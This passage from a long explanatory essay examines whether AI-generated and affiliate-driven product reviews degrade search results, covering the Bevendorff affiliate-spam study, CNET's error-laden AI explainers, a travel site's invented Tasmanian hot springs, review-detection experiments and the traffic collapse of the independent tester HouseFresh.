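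*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) suggests why MS MARCO has this effect. The passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection and slightly more specific in their wording. A retriever can learn to treat these features as signs of relevance, and AI rewrites have them too. In tests on 14 datasets, all five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every dataset, though not always by a significant margin. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results, and one of them favoured human text on 12 of the 14. Perplexity correlated only very weakly with the scores (about −0.02 to −0.03), so it is probably a small part of what the retrievers learn.

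It isn't known whether Google's systems have the same preference. Google uses neural models to match queries with pages, but it trains its own and combines them with links, clicks and other signals. These experiments also used old AI text. Llama 2's prose is more predictable than a person's, but He and Govindan found that text from several current models is similar to human writing on a related measure.

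The experiments also compared two versions of the same information, so they don't show that an invented review would beat a real one. They apply more closely to a publisher who has a model rewrite someone else's review. A retriever with this bias could score the rewrite above the original, and the reviewer who tested the product would then need links, clicks and reputation to rank above the copy.

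## Have product-review searches got worse?

People were complaining about Google's product results before ChatGPT existed. Typically, they said that a search for the best vacuum cleaner returned list after list written to earn commissions. Bevendorff and colleagues tested this complaint in what is still the main academic study of affiliate pages in search. They collected results from August 2022 to September 2023, so their findings don't cover what shoppers see today.

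### A year of "best" searches

The researchers made their queries by putting "best" in front of product categories from two public lists, one of them Google's. They dropped categories that don't suit product reviews, such as crops and live animals, which left 7,392 queries. Some were common searches ("best headphones") and others were rare ("best anvils").

For each query, the researchers saved the top 20 unpaid results in English from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results. DuckDuckGo's results were nearly the same as Bing's, so the study in effect compares Google with Bing. Each round of searches produced about 148,000 results. The first round took place on 24 August 2022, and the rest ran about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023.

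For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, an academic search engine that uses the keyword method BM25. It searched the part of ClueWeb22, a research collection of web pages, that holds 200 million of the most popular ones. ChatNoir is crude because it looks only at a page's text, but publishers have little reason to tailor their pages to it.

A program counted the affiliate links on every page by comparing link addresses with the patterns of nine large networks, including Amazon's and Awin's. It could follow links from four link-shortening services but not links that pass through a redirect on the publisher's own site, so it probably missed some affiliate links. Another program classified a page as a review if its headings contained phrases such as "top picks" or "we've tested". The researchers checked 200 pages by hand and found that this program had classified 79%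 of them correctly.

### How many results had affiliate links

The first two columns of figures come from the study. The last divides one by the other to adjust for some sources containing more reviews than others.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages classified as reviews | Affiliate pages per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 54 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 71 |
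| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 69 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 46 |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% | 34 |

Affiliate links were about 12 times as common in Google's results as in ClueWeb22. That comparison isn't very informative, because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping, while someone who types "best headphones" wants reviews. ChatNoir answered the same queries, so it is a fairer comparison. Google returned 1.6 times as many affiliate pages as ChatNoir, but only about 1.2 times as many relative to the number of reviews. Bing differed more from ChatNoir on both measures. The researchers suggest that publishers optimise their pages for Google and Bing, but point out that ChatNoir may be worse at finding reviews or have fewer to find.

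According to the paper's abstract, the majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, but in the paper's own figures the share was below 50% for each of the three search engines. The introduction makes the narrower claim that most high-ranking product reviews use it, which is more plausible because affiliate links were more common near the top of the results.

An affiliate link isn't evidence of a bad review. Wirecutter, the New York Times's review site, earns commissions, and the researchers classified it as an authentic reviewer that really tests products. They put only one of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results in that class. The rest were 14 magazines or newspapers, 14 shops, 7 content farms, 5 social media sites and 4 spam sites. Spam sites were more common on other search engines, making up 14 of the 62 most frequent sites on Bing and 19 of 62 on DuckDuckGo.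 Each site is counted once, so Amazon, which appeared all year, counts the same as a spam site that lasted a few weeks.

### Can software recognise a bad review?

The 6.6 million results were too many to read, so the researchers used software to measure features of the text that might correlate with poor quality. One of them is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "This blender is the best blender for the money" has nine words, seven of them different, so its ratio is 0.78. "The motor stalled on frozen berries after two minutes" also has nine words but repeats none, so its ratio is 1.

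The second sentence is more useful to a shopper, which fits the pattern the researchers relied on. But exceptions are easy to find. "We tested the blender and the blender leaked on the counter" is also useful, yet its ratio is 0.73, lower than the slogan's.

They also measured the function word ratio, the share of words such as "the" and "of", and the Flesch score, which estimates how easy a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences. For an earlier talk, *The Impact of Online Affiliate Marketing on Web Search*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2022) had derived these measures from Google's advice to site owners, keeping only what software could check efficiently. They dropped the advice to avoid spelling mistakes, for example, because checking it on millions of pages would have taken too many resources. They found that pages with more than 40 affiliate links were almost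 always spam, but surface features alone weren't enough to tell most other kinds of affiliate page apart.

None of the measures shows whether anyone used the product. In *Improving Product Review ranking, one year on* (2022), Google asks reviewers who call a product the best to explain why and to include first-hand evidence. A page could follow that advice fully and still have a low type-token ratio.

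In the search results, higher-ranked pages had slightly lower type-token ratios and more function words, which Bevendorff and colleagues interpret as signs of repetitive and possibly mass-produced text. Higher-ranked pages were also longer, though, and a longer text repeats more of its words whoever writes it. According to Heaps' law, a text of $L$ words with $V$ different ones has a ratio of roughly

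$$\frac{V}{L} = \alpha L^{\beta - 1}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the kind of text and $\beta$ is less than 1. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) confirms that very large collections of text follow this pattern closely. If $\beta$ is 0.8, which is an assumption, a page that is half as long again will have a ratio about 8% lower. In the study, the average page had somewhere between 1,200 and 2,000 words depending on its rank, while the average type-token ratio stayed between about 0.415 and 0.43, a difference of less than 4%. Length alone could therefore explain the extra repetition near the top. Researchers who want to compare texts of different lengths can use measures designed to avoid this problem, as *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022) explains.

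Higher-ranked pages may also have had a larger share of function words because more of them were reviews. Reviews are written in sentences, which need function words, while a shop's product listing consists largely of names and numbers. The share would therefore be larger even if the reviews themselves were no worse. Higher-ranked pages were also easier to read, which most shoppers would consider an advantage.

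Reviews with affiliate links also used a less varied vocabulary, as measured by type-token ratio, than reviews without them. Bevendorff and colleagues call this a strong indicator of lower quality, but a guide to ten pairs of headphones will mention battery life ten times even if the reviewer tested them all carefully.

### Near-perfect correlations between averages

In the study, a page's rank and its number of affiliate links had a correlation of −0.99. On Google, the average number of affiliate links fell by about 0.2 with each step down the results, so pages at position 1 had, on average, nearly four more than pages at position 20.

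This correlation is between averages, and individual pages vary far more. Suppose the number of affiliate links has a standard deviation of 8 from page to page (an assumed figure). The standard deviation of the ranks from 1 to 20 is about 5.8, so the correlation for individual pages would be

$$r = -0.2 \times \frac{5.8}{8} \approx -0.14$$

Rank would then account for about 2% of the variation in affiliate links. But each round of searches returned more than 7,000 pages at every rank, and averaging that many pages cancels out nearly all of the differences between them. The averages for the 20 ranks would therefore lie almost exactly on a straight line, with a correlation stronger than −0.99.

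Bevendorff and colleagues note that their chart "allows no conclusions about individual pages", so a shopper can't infer that the first result is worse than the tenth. The correlation between affiliate links and rank also doesn't show that the links improve a page's rank. Publishers probably work harder to raise the rank of the pages that earn the most, and those pages have the most affiliate links.

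### Spam that left and came back

The study covers eleven substantial updates to Google's ranking systems. The researchers tracked the most heavily monetised pages using the 95th percentile of affiliate links, the number that only one page in 20 exceeded. On Google, this number dropped sharply after September 2022, and by smaller amounts after updates in February and April 2023. It rose slowly again between updates.

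The first drop was the largest, and it happened in the two months between the first and second rounds. Google released two relevant updates in that time, one aimed at unhelpful content and one at product reviews, and the study can't separate their effects. The improvement over the whole year also depends heavily on the first round, because it is the only measurement from before the updates.

Spam sites seldom lasted long. Some began as apparently legitimate review sites, then switched to publishing copied Amazon search results in bulk. Content farms and a few of the bigger spam sites, such as findthisbest.com, were harder to get rid of, though they often disappeared after an update, at least for a while. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that neither search engines nor publishers were clearly winning, and that spam would probably go on entering and leaving the results as each adjusted to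 the other.

Bing improved more than Google, though it started from a worse position. Its 95th percentile fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Microsoft discloses less about its updates than Google does, so the researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft had cracked down on affiliate spam or had benefited from Google's efforts. A spam site that loses its visitors from Google may shut down, which also removes it from Bing.

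In the last two rounds, the average number of affiliate links also fell more slowly down Google's results, by 0.07 per position instead of 0.2. That reduced the difference between positions 1 and 20 from nearly four links to little more than one. The study ended too soon to show whether this would last.

The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) fell steadily in the results of all three search engines, which the researchers take as a sign that text quality may have declined even as the worst affiliate spam receded. They describe this as a fall in the average, but their chart tracks the 95th percentile, where the least repetitive pages are. The ratio there is around 0.9, compared with about 0.42 for the average page, and only a very short text is likely to reach 0.9. The fall might therefore mean that very short pages had become rarer in the results, or a little longer,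 so it is weak evidence that 1,500-word reviews were getting worse.

The researchers also suggest that some of the repetitive text may be AI-generated, but they didn't run an AI detector. Their measurements began three months before ChatGPT's release, when content farms were already publishing repetitive text. AI text has become far more common since the study ended, so a new study might find a different mix of pages even if the number of affiliate links hasn't changed.

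### The headlines and Google's reply

News outlets covered the study in January 2024, often under headlines that contradicted its main finding about Google. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* was one of the first. OpenWebSearch.eu, the European project that funded the work and is building an alternative web index, asked whether Google was getting worse and answered "New research says yes" in its headline.

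Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that Google's results "seem to have improved to some extent" on affiliate spam, while text quality gradually declined in all three search engines. Some of the confusion about their findings comes from the paper's own wording. It is titled "Is Google Getting Worse?", and they write in the introduction that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game" against spam, which is gloomier than most of their data. They have no data from before August 2022, so they can't show whether Google was better in 2015 or 2019, which is what many of the complaints are about.

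Barry Schwartz, who runs the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, noticed the mismatch and asked on X whether he had misread the study. Google's Search Liaison account replied that the study did find an improvement, "despite headlines out there saying the opposite". By Google's count, the paper's chart of the most frequent sites included two spam sites at the start and one at the end. Google also noted that the study didn't cover its later updates. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* identifies one of these as a reviews update in November 2023. It adds that Google would no longer confirm such updates, which makes their effects harder to study.

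Google was right about the headlines, but its reply on X left out the finding about text quality. A fall from two spam sites to one is too small to mean much. The chart also covers only the most common sites, so it would not show spam spread across hundreds of small ones.

A Google spokesperson raised a different objection in Confino (2024), *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, a Fortune article. The spokesperson said the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the billions of other searches people make. This is a fair objection to headlines about Google as a whole, but it doesn't help people who are searching for product reviews. The spokesperson also said that many third parties had found Google's results much better than its competitors' for other kinds of search, but didn't name them in the quoted statement.

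Bing did better than Google in a later comparison, *The enshittification of online search?* (2025). In October 2023, the researchers put 1,467 questions about the programming language Python to Google, Bing and Apple's search engine. They assumed that Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, gives the best advice, and measured how high each search engine ranked it. Its average position was 1.9 on Bing and 2.8 on Google. The test gave no credit for good answers on other sites, so it measures quality no better than the type-token ratio does. But it shows that Google's lead depends on the kind of search and on how researchers define quality.

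### After September 2023

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study as of December 2026, although Bevendorff and colleagues made their code public. *The enshittification of online search?* notes that hardly any research has followed search quality over time, and its own test covers a single month. *GEOHunter* (2026), a paper about a network that tries to influence AI answers, still uses the study's site counts from 2022 and 2023 to compare what different kinds of search spam promote.

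Google's results changed a great deal within weeks of the last round. Glen Allsopp, whose search-marketing publication now belongs to Ahrefs, had been tracking 10,000 product searches such as "best electric toothbrush". *Affiliate SEO* reports that Reddit rose from the 160th most common site in July 2023 to the most common by October. It appeared in the top ten for 6,699 of the searches, nearly twice as many as the New York Times, the second most common site, but ranked first in only 17.

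Reddit could be an improvement on a content farm, since forum users may well have used the product, but sending searchers there didn't get rid of affiliate links. Search Engine Land's *Reddit shown excessively in Google product review search results, study finds* covers Allsopp's follow-up, in which Google displayed a box of forum discussions for 77% of the searches. More than half of the top-ranked Reddit threads he examined seemed to have affiliate links in the comments. Lily Ray, the consultant who later tracked customers of AI content tools, told Confino that spammers were posting links anywhere Google's new preference for user-generated content might benefit them.

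Video reviews aren't dependable either, although viewers can at least see whether the reviewer has the product. For *Product Spam on YouTube* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues used three search engines to collect YouTube reviews of several thousand products, then analysed the subtitles. They judged at least a third of the videos to be spam or low-quality productions.

A repeat of the original study would also have to cover more than the list of links. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI product advice, put 117 real shopping questions to Google three times each in September 2026. The researchers were able to collect an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages, in 38% of these searches. Someone who reads only that summary may never see the 20 results that Bevendorff and colleagues would have counted.

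## Do readers lose money, time or safety?

A bad page matters to readers only if it leaves them worse off. They could buy a worse product than they would have otherwise, act on a false claim, waste time on pages that don't help, or believe that somebody tested a product when nobody did. Reporters have documented false claims in detail, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether people can recognise AI text. It is much harder to show that someone bought the wrong headphones, because the buyer may never find out that another pair was better.

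### A worse purchase

To measure what readers lose, researchers would have to compare what they bought with what they would have bought after reading a better page. Consider a small bedroom that needs about 80 cubic feet of clean air a minute, and six hypothetical purifiers that deliver 40, 55, 70, 80, 90 and 110 on a setting quiet enough for sleep. A reviewer who measured all six would recommend the one that delivers 110. If a bulk publisher recommended one at random, its readers would get 74 on average, and half of them would own a purifier too weak for the room.

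Bulk publishers can use the manufacturers' ratings instead of picking at random. These ratings describe performance at the highest fan speed. If they are also a good guide to performance on the quiet setting, readers of the AI-written page will do nearly as well as readers of the tested review. If the top-rated machines get their ratings from fans too loud to sleep beside, readers of the AI-written page could do worse than by picking at random. So the loss depends on how well sellers' claims predict what a tester would find, which probably varies a lot between products. A seller's figure for a phone's storage is usually right, but a promise of "all-day comfort" is weak evidence that a product is comfortable.

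Researchers could settle this for a given product by randomly assigning shoppers to read reviews based on product testing, AI-written pages or nothing, letting them choose, and then testing what they chose. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) used a similar experiment to compare a chat interface with ordinary search for live events. It measured how much participants valued the event they had picked, using a method that rewards honesty. In the usual version, participants state the most they would pay, then buy at a randomly drawn price if it is no higher than that amount. They have no reason to exaggerate, which could make them overpay, or to understate, which could make them miss a good deal.

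Participants who had only the chat interface put a lower value on their chosen event, searched for longer, and were less satisfied with both the event and the search. The experiment varied the search tool, not who wrote the pages, so it isn't evidence about affiliate pages. Researchers could use the same measures to study those pages, but they would need to ask shoppers again after a month of using the product, because a persuasive fake review could raise a shopper's initial valuation.

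### CNET's finance explainers

CNET, a technology news site, is the best-documented case of AI-written affiliate pages with false facts. The Verge reported that Red Ventures, which owned CNET at the time, published pages designed to rank for searches by people close to a financial decision, and earned affiliate fees when they signed up for products such as credit cards. Affiliate-industry sites put the fee at around $250 per card, and a New York Times article put it as high as $900.

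In November 2022, CNET began using an in-house AI tool to draft explainers such as "How to Close A Bank Account". It published 77 of them under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click around to find a note about the AI. Futurism reported the practice in January 2023 and then found errors in one of the articles. CNET audited all 77 and paused the project, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*.

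The worst-known article was about compound interest. If a saver deposits $P$ at an annual rate $r$, compounded once a year, then after $t$ years

$$\text{balance} = P(1+r)^t, \qquad \text{interest earned} = P(1+r)^t - P$$

A $10,000 deposit at 3% earns $300 in a year, bringing the balance to $10,300. The article said the saver would earn $10,300, about 34 times the correct amount. Gizmodo counted at least five significant errors in the article, including a claim that one-year certificates of deposit (savings accounts with a fixed term) compound only annually.

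Many readers would notice an error as large as $10,000. The claim about certificates is easier to believe, but a saver who believed it would lose only about $4 a year on $10,000 at 3%, because monthly compounding earns about $304 instead of $300. None of these reports identifies a reader who lost money.

Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported that CNET had corrected 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%. CNET's editor-in-chief said a small number needed substantial correction and others had minor problems, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. In some articles, CNET also replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". Futurism had pointed to a CNET article on overdraft fees with nearly the same phrasing as an earlier Forbes Advisor article.

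CNET defended itself by saying that humans make mistakes too, Vice reported. The 53% would be more informative with a comparable figure for similar explainers by CNET's human writers, which these reports don't give. But CNET also said that its editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and revised the AI's text before publication, so the errors got past the kind of human review that is supposed to make AI drafts safe.

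### Hot springs in Tasmania

In July 2025 the website of Tasmania Tours, a small travel company, published a list of the seven best hot-spring experiences in Tasmania for 2026. The list included Weldborough Hot Springs, which do not exist, and described them as a "tranquil haven" in the forests of the north-east. Weldborough is a village about 110 kilometres from Launceston. The local river is very cold, and most of the people who go into it are prospectors in wetsuits.

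Kristy Probert, who owns the village hotel, began getting calls about the springs in September. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) quotes her as saying that she was soon getting about five calls a day, and that at least two or three people a day turned up looking for the springs. If that lasted two months, at least 120 people made the trip. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) adds that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland took a detour to get there.

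The company's owner said an outside marketing firm had used AI to produce the post. He normally reviewed posts, but this one went online while he was abroad. "Our AI has messed up completely," he said. The company has since deleted the post.

In this case, unlike the CNET one, people acted on the false claim and lost time and fuel. The visitor numbers come from one hotel owner, and neither report covers how visitors found the post. Some may have found it through a search or heard about the springs from an AI assistant that repeated the error.

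Neither report mentions injuries, but a similar mistake could cause them. Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher, told Ralphs that she had seen AI suggestions for day walks that were wrong about the length, difficulty or weather, and that some of Tasmania's remote walks have no phone coverage. She was talking about AI travel advice in general, including chatbots as well as web pages.

### How often are the facts wrong?

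*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 newspaper articles that the detector Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. At least one hallucinated claim, meaning a fluent but false or unsupported statement, appeared in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. Typical errors were invented quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events.

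A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but AI may not be the cause of all of it. Pangram found signs of AI in 9.3% of articles from papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger ones, and small papers usually have fewer editors to catch mistakes. News articles contain more quotes and dates than a list of air purifiers, so the 41% figure may not apply to affiliate pages. Across the web, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors.

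The subject of the errors also matters more than their number. A reader given the wrong fan speed loses some sleep, but one who followed a cleaning guide that recommended mixing bleach with vinegar would make chlorine gas. Google seems more cautious about subjects where mistakes are dangerous, since few of the health articles in SE Ranking's experiment stayed in its index. That limits how many people see such mistakes through Google, though the few articles that remained could still include a dangerous one.

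### Time spent on useless pages

Researchers could measure lost time by timing people on the same shopping task with and without AI-written pages in the results. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* shows that search time differs measurably between search tools, so a difference between sets of results should be measurable too.

In He and Govindan's how-to searches on Bing, about one result in 13 came from an AI-dominant site. Someone who opens three results at random would have about a 21% chance of landing on at least one such site. If each visit to one wastes 30 seconds, the average loss is about 7 seconds per search. This rough estimate overstates the loss by assuming that every page on these sites is useless, but the count also missed many AI-dominant sites.

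Seven seconds is not much for one person, but it can be worth more than the publisher earns from the visit. At the illustrative rate of $4.80 per 1,000 visits, and with readers' time valued at $15 an hour, the time wasted on a useless page is worth more than the page earns once each visitor loses a little over one second. The publisher has no financial reason to prevent this, because it doesn't pay for the readers' time.

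### Can people tell who wrote a review?

Readers who can recognise an AI-written review can at least treat it with suspicion. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* tested this ability in 288 British adults. Each participant read 50 short reviews of home and kitchen products, half of them real Amazon reviews and half written by OpenAI's o1 model, and judged each one real or fake.

With equal numbers of both kinds, accuracy is

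$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - a}{2}$$

where $h$ is the share of human-written reviews that people judged to be real, and $a$ is the share of AI-written reviews that they judged to be real. In the experiment, $h$ was 65.8% and $a$ was 64.2%, so accuracy was 50.8%, barely better than tossing a coin. People called about two-thirds of the reviews real whoever had written them. Their confidence was much higher than their accuracy, and those who felt surer were no more likely to be right.

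The more stars a review gave, the more likely participants were to judge it fake, which made them more accurate on AI-written reviews (a correlation of 0.75 between stars and accuracy) but less accurate on real ones (−0.72). This distrust of praise may help a bulk publisher whose pages list a few faults for each product, because the faults could make a page more believable even if the model generated them without evidence.

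Balázs Kovács got similar results with restaurant reviews in *The Turing test of online reviews* (2024), even when he paid people for accuracy. His two experiments had 301 participants in total, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars*. In the first, participants identified the source correctly about half the time. In the second, they judged 64% of the AI-written reviews to be human but only 53% of the human ones. If they saw equal numbers of each, they were right about 44.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

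These texts were much shorter than a typical buying guide, so they gave readers less evidence to judge by. The real reviews in *Hidden Persuaders* averaged 36 words and the fake ones 66, whereas the average page in Bevendorff and colleagues' study of product searches had at least 1,200. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, summarises earlier experiments. In six of these, with 4,600 participants, people judging short self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But people who used language models every day for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the passages that gave it away.

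Familiarity with language models made no difference in *Hidden Persuaders*. The length of the texts may explain this, or daily writing with a model may teach people more than the study's five-point familiarity question could measure. Either way, the reader most likely to trust an AI-written buying guide is probably someone who seldom uses AI. Labels don't help much either. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* examined a sample of 200 articles that Pangram had flagged and found that 96.5% of the authors hadn't disclosed any use of AI.

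Recognising AI text also doesn't tell readers whether the reviewer tested the product. A reviewer who measured six purifiers and had a model write up the results has not misled readers about the testing. AdVon's invented reviewers would have misled them even if people had written every word. A more useful experiment would show people full-length reviews, some by people who had used the product and some by people who hadn't, and ask them to tell which were which.

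### The case for the defence

One defence of AI-written pages is that human-written pages were often just as bad. Search Engine Land's *Is AI-written content replacing cheap old content farms?* compares Red Ventures' AI-written pages to the content farms that Google's Panda system targeted in 2011. A former CNET employee told The Verge that the human and AI articles on personal finance were nearly indistinguishable in quality, but said this did not make them good.

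AI-written product reviews may do readers little extra harm, because the number of places near the top of Google's results is fixed and each new page there displaces another. If an AI-written list replaces an article by someone who was paid $15 and never touched the product, the reader loses very little. Bevendorff and colleagues found hardly any authentic reviewers among the sites that appeared most often in Google's product results, so most of the pages that AI could replace probably weren't based on tests either. The newspaper study is evidence against this view, since its human-written articles had far fewer false claims than the AI-written ones. But those articles came from newspapers, which have higher standards than content farms.

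AI text can also be accurate, and it can answer questions that no publisher would pay a person to answer. The owner of a discontinued espresso machine would be glad of a page on how to descale it, and a model that has the manual can write a good one for a few cents. Without the model, that page wouldn't exist.

Errors are hardest to catch when a page answers a neglected question. A reader can check one review of popular headphones against ten others, but has nothing to compare with the only page about hot springs in Weldborough. A model with no reliable source may also invent an answer to fit the title. So answering neglected questions is a defence for publishers that give the model a manual or other good data, but not for those that give it only a topic and ask for confident prose.

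A recommendation that earns a commission can still be right, as Wirecutter shows. Commissions probably distort advice more when some choices pay more than others. Amazon pays the same rate on every pair of headphones, so a publisher earns more on an expensive pair but has no reason to prefer one brand to another at the same price. Referral fees for credit cards can differ by card, which gives a publisher a reason to recommend the card that pays best. The choice of audience can make this worse. Futurism described Red Ventures as targeting questions that people with low financial literacy would ask, such as "What Is a Credit Card?", and steering them towards affiliate links for cards and loans.

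Finally, readers can leave a page, and they have good reason to if it opens with three paragraphs on the importance of clean air. Those who stay can still read customer reviews before buying or send the product back. Checking worked for some people in Tasmania. Probert got more calls than visitors, so some callers presumably stayed at home after she told them the truth. But readers have to suspect a problem before they check, and the experiments suggest that many won't suspect one. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) argues that AI-written reviews that are hard to spot distort the signals consumers rely on and can lead to inefficient markets. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure what anyone lost.

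### AI, commissions and untested claims

CNET had similar problems without AI. A former CNET Money writer recalled in Futurism that their first assignment was an explainer, full of affiliate links, on Amazon's interest-free payment options, which the writer had never used. In The Verge's *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say*, former employees described pressure to change stories and reviews because of Red Ventures' dealings with advertisers. One said people at CNET were "more afraid of Red Ventures than they are of AI".

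| Case | Who drafted the text | What the publisher stood to gain | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET on compound interest | AI, then edited by staff | Affiliate fees on financial products | False figures |
| Tasmania Tours on hot springs | AI, through a marketing firm | Customers for its own tours | An invented attraction |
| CNET on Amazon's payment options | A person | Affiliate fees | The writer had never used them |
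| CNET stories and reviews involving advertisers | People | Good relations with advertisers | Pressure to change the text |
| AdVon's product reviews | People and AI, in disputed proportions | Commissions and fees from sellers | Invented reviewers and untested products |

The Tasmania case is the clearest example of harm from AI, because the company had nothing to gain, not even a commission, from sending people to springs that didn't exist. A lazy human writer might have copied a description of a real spring from another site, but would have been less likely to invent one. At CNET, AI produced the false figures, but affiliate fees were the reason a technology site was publishing pages about savings accounts.

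Researchers could measure how much each factor contributes by writing eight versions of the same buying guide, covering every combination of human or AI text, commission or no commission, and tested or untested products. They would give each version to a different group of shoppers and compare what the groups bought. Testing would probably make the biggest difference for products such as purifiers and headphones, whose faults appear only in use. For a guide to phone storage, testing might make almost no difference, and a careful AI-written page could do as well as a person's.

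## What does it do to honest reviewers and to the variety of the web?

A reviewer who buys six air purifiers and measures them has to earn the money back from readers who may not realise that the tests took place. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what this kind of ignorance can do to a market. Sellers know which of their cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The cars still on offer are worse on average, so buyers lower their offers and more owners drop out, until nearly all the cars left are lemons.

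### Five review sites

Suppose five sites review air purifiers, get equal traffic and spend $0, $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year on testing. Suppose each dollar of testing improves the advice enough to bring in $1.50 in commissions, as long as readers can tell which sites test. The site that spends $400 would earn $600, and every site that tests would make a profit.

If readers can't tell the sites apart, they respond to the average quality, and each site earns 1.5 times the average spending. In the table, a site that loses money closes at the end of the year, and a bulk publisher that tests nothing takes over its traffic.

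| Year | Spending on testing at the five sites | Income per site | Sites that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0, $100, $200, $300, $400 | $300 | The $400 site |
| 2 | $0, $0, $100, $200, $300 | $180 | The $200 and $300 sites |
| 3 | $0, $0, $0, $0, $100 | $30 | The $100 site |
| 4 | $0 at all five | $0 | None |

After three years in the model, nobody tests purifiers, even though the tests were worth more than they cost. In reality, sites' incomes wouldn't fall to zero, because people with smoky bedrooms would buy purifiers anyway, but that would leave the sites that don't test even better off. The result doesn't depend on AI, though AI makes it quicker and cheaper to replace sites that close.

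The collapse depends on readers having no other way to support a site they like. If the $400 site had 20 subscribers each paying $5 a year, it would break even in the first year. The average would stay at $200, and none of the other sites would have to close. Direct visits and income from videos could have the same effect. A search engine could also prevent the collapse by ranking the tested reviews higher, even if readers never learned the difference.

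Akerlof suggested brand names as a remedy, since a seller with a reputation has something to lose. But while buyers discover a bad car when it breaks down, they may never find out that an air purifier is weak. Reputation can also mislead readers when a publisher leases its name to someone else, as Forbes did.

### What HouseFresh documented

HouseFresh, a small site run by Gisele Navarro and her husband Danny Ashton, buys air purifiers and tests them with incense smoke. It carries no display advertising and earns affiliate commissions. In February 2024, it published a long complaint that magazines were outranking it with recommendations for products they hadn't properly tested.

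Better Homes & Gardens, which ranked first for "best air purifier for pets", said it had tested 67 purifiers in a laboratory in Iowa. HouseFresh could find no individual reviews or test data on the magazine's site. In early July 2022, the magazine's list mentioned no tests. Less than three weeks later, just before a Google update on product reviews, the magazine claimed 38 tests. Real Simple, which has the same owner, claimed to have tested 56 purifiers. It quoted the same expert and used the same photographer. BuzzFeed's list of 22 purifiers relied on pictures and customer reviews from Amazon.

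This is good evidence that the lists gave readers little to check, but it doesn't prove that the magazines tested nothing. HouseFresh accepted that their owner, Dotdash Meredith, might have paid a laboratory. HouseFresh's test of one product is more persuasive. Better Homes & Gardens recommended the $360 Molekule Air Mini+ for small rooms, but HouseFresh found that it took three times as long to clear smoke as machines at a third of the price. At the 3% commission HouseFresh reports receiving, a publisher would earn $10.80 from the Molekule and $3.60 from a $120 rival.

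Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab searched for purifiers and found HouseFresh at result 60, far below the magazines. But Google didn't rank every product tester low. Its top result for "best air purifier reviews" was Wirecutter, which tests products and belongs to the New York Times.

Google's Search Liaison account replied that it had passed the post to the search team and wanted results to include both small and large publications. It added that Google's systems don't rank a page higher just because it says "I tested this!", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Responds To Evidence Of Reviews Algorithm Bias*. That is sensible, since any publisher can add the sentence, but it leaves Google relying on other signals. The article speculated that big brands had gained an advantage because people tend to click on familiar names. Danny Sullivan, who spoke for Google as Search Liaison, also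 said that Google should reward the best content "regardless of site size" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024).

Less than three weeks after the post, HouseFresh's search traffic fell by 91% during Google's March 2024 update. HouseFresh (2024) put the total fall since October 2023 at 95%, from 4,000 visitors a day to 200. These figures imply that the site had about 2,200 visitors a day before the March update, so nearly half of the loss came earlier. Its guide to budget purifiers, previously second on Google, now ranked below magazine lists, Quora advice from 2016 and 64 shopping listings.

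Most of the remaining 200 visitors had searched for the site by name. These readers could tell HouseFresh from its competitors, but there were too few of them to make up for the lost income. The site may have been earning more per visitor than a bulk publisher does. At the illustrative half a cent a visit, 4,000 visitors a day would bring in only about $7,000 a year, hardly enough to support a team that buys its own products.

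### Recovery, with a lot of luck

HouseFresh survived by finding readers elsewhere. It opened a Reddit forum in March 2024, because Reddit threads were ranking when its own pages weren't, and it expanded its YouTube channel. AdExchanger reports that HouseFresh also began offering subscriptions through services such as Patreon. When a manufacturer threatened to sue HouseFresh over a critical review, the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips covered the dispute in a video that got millions of views.

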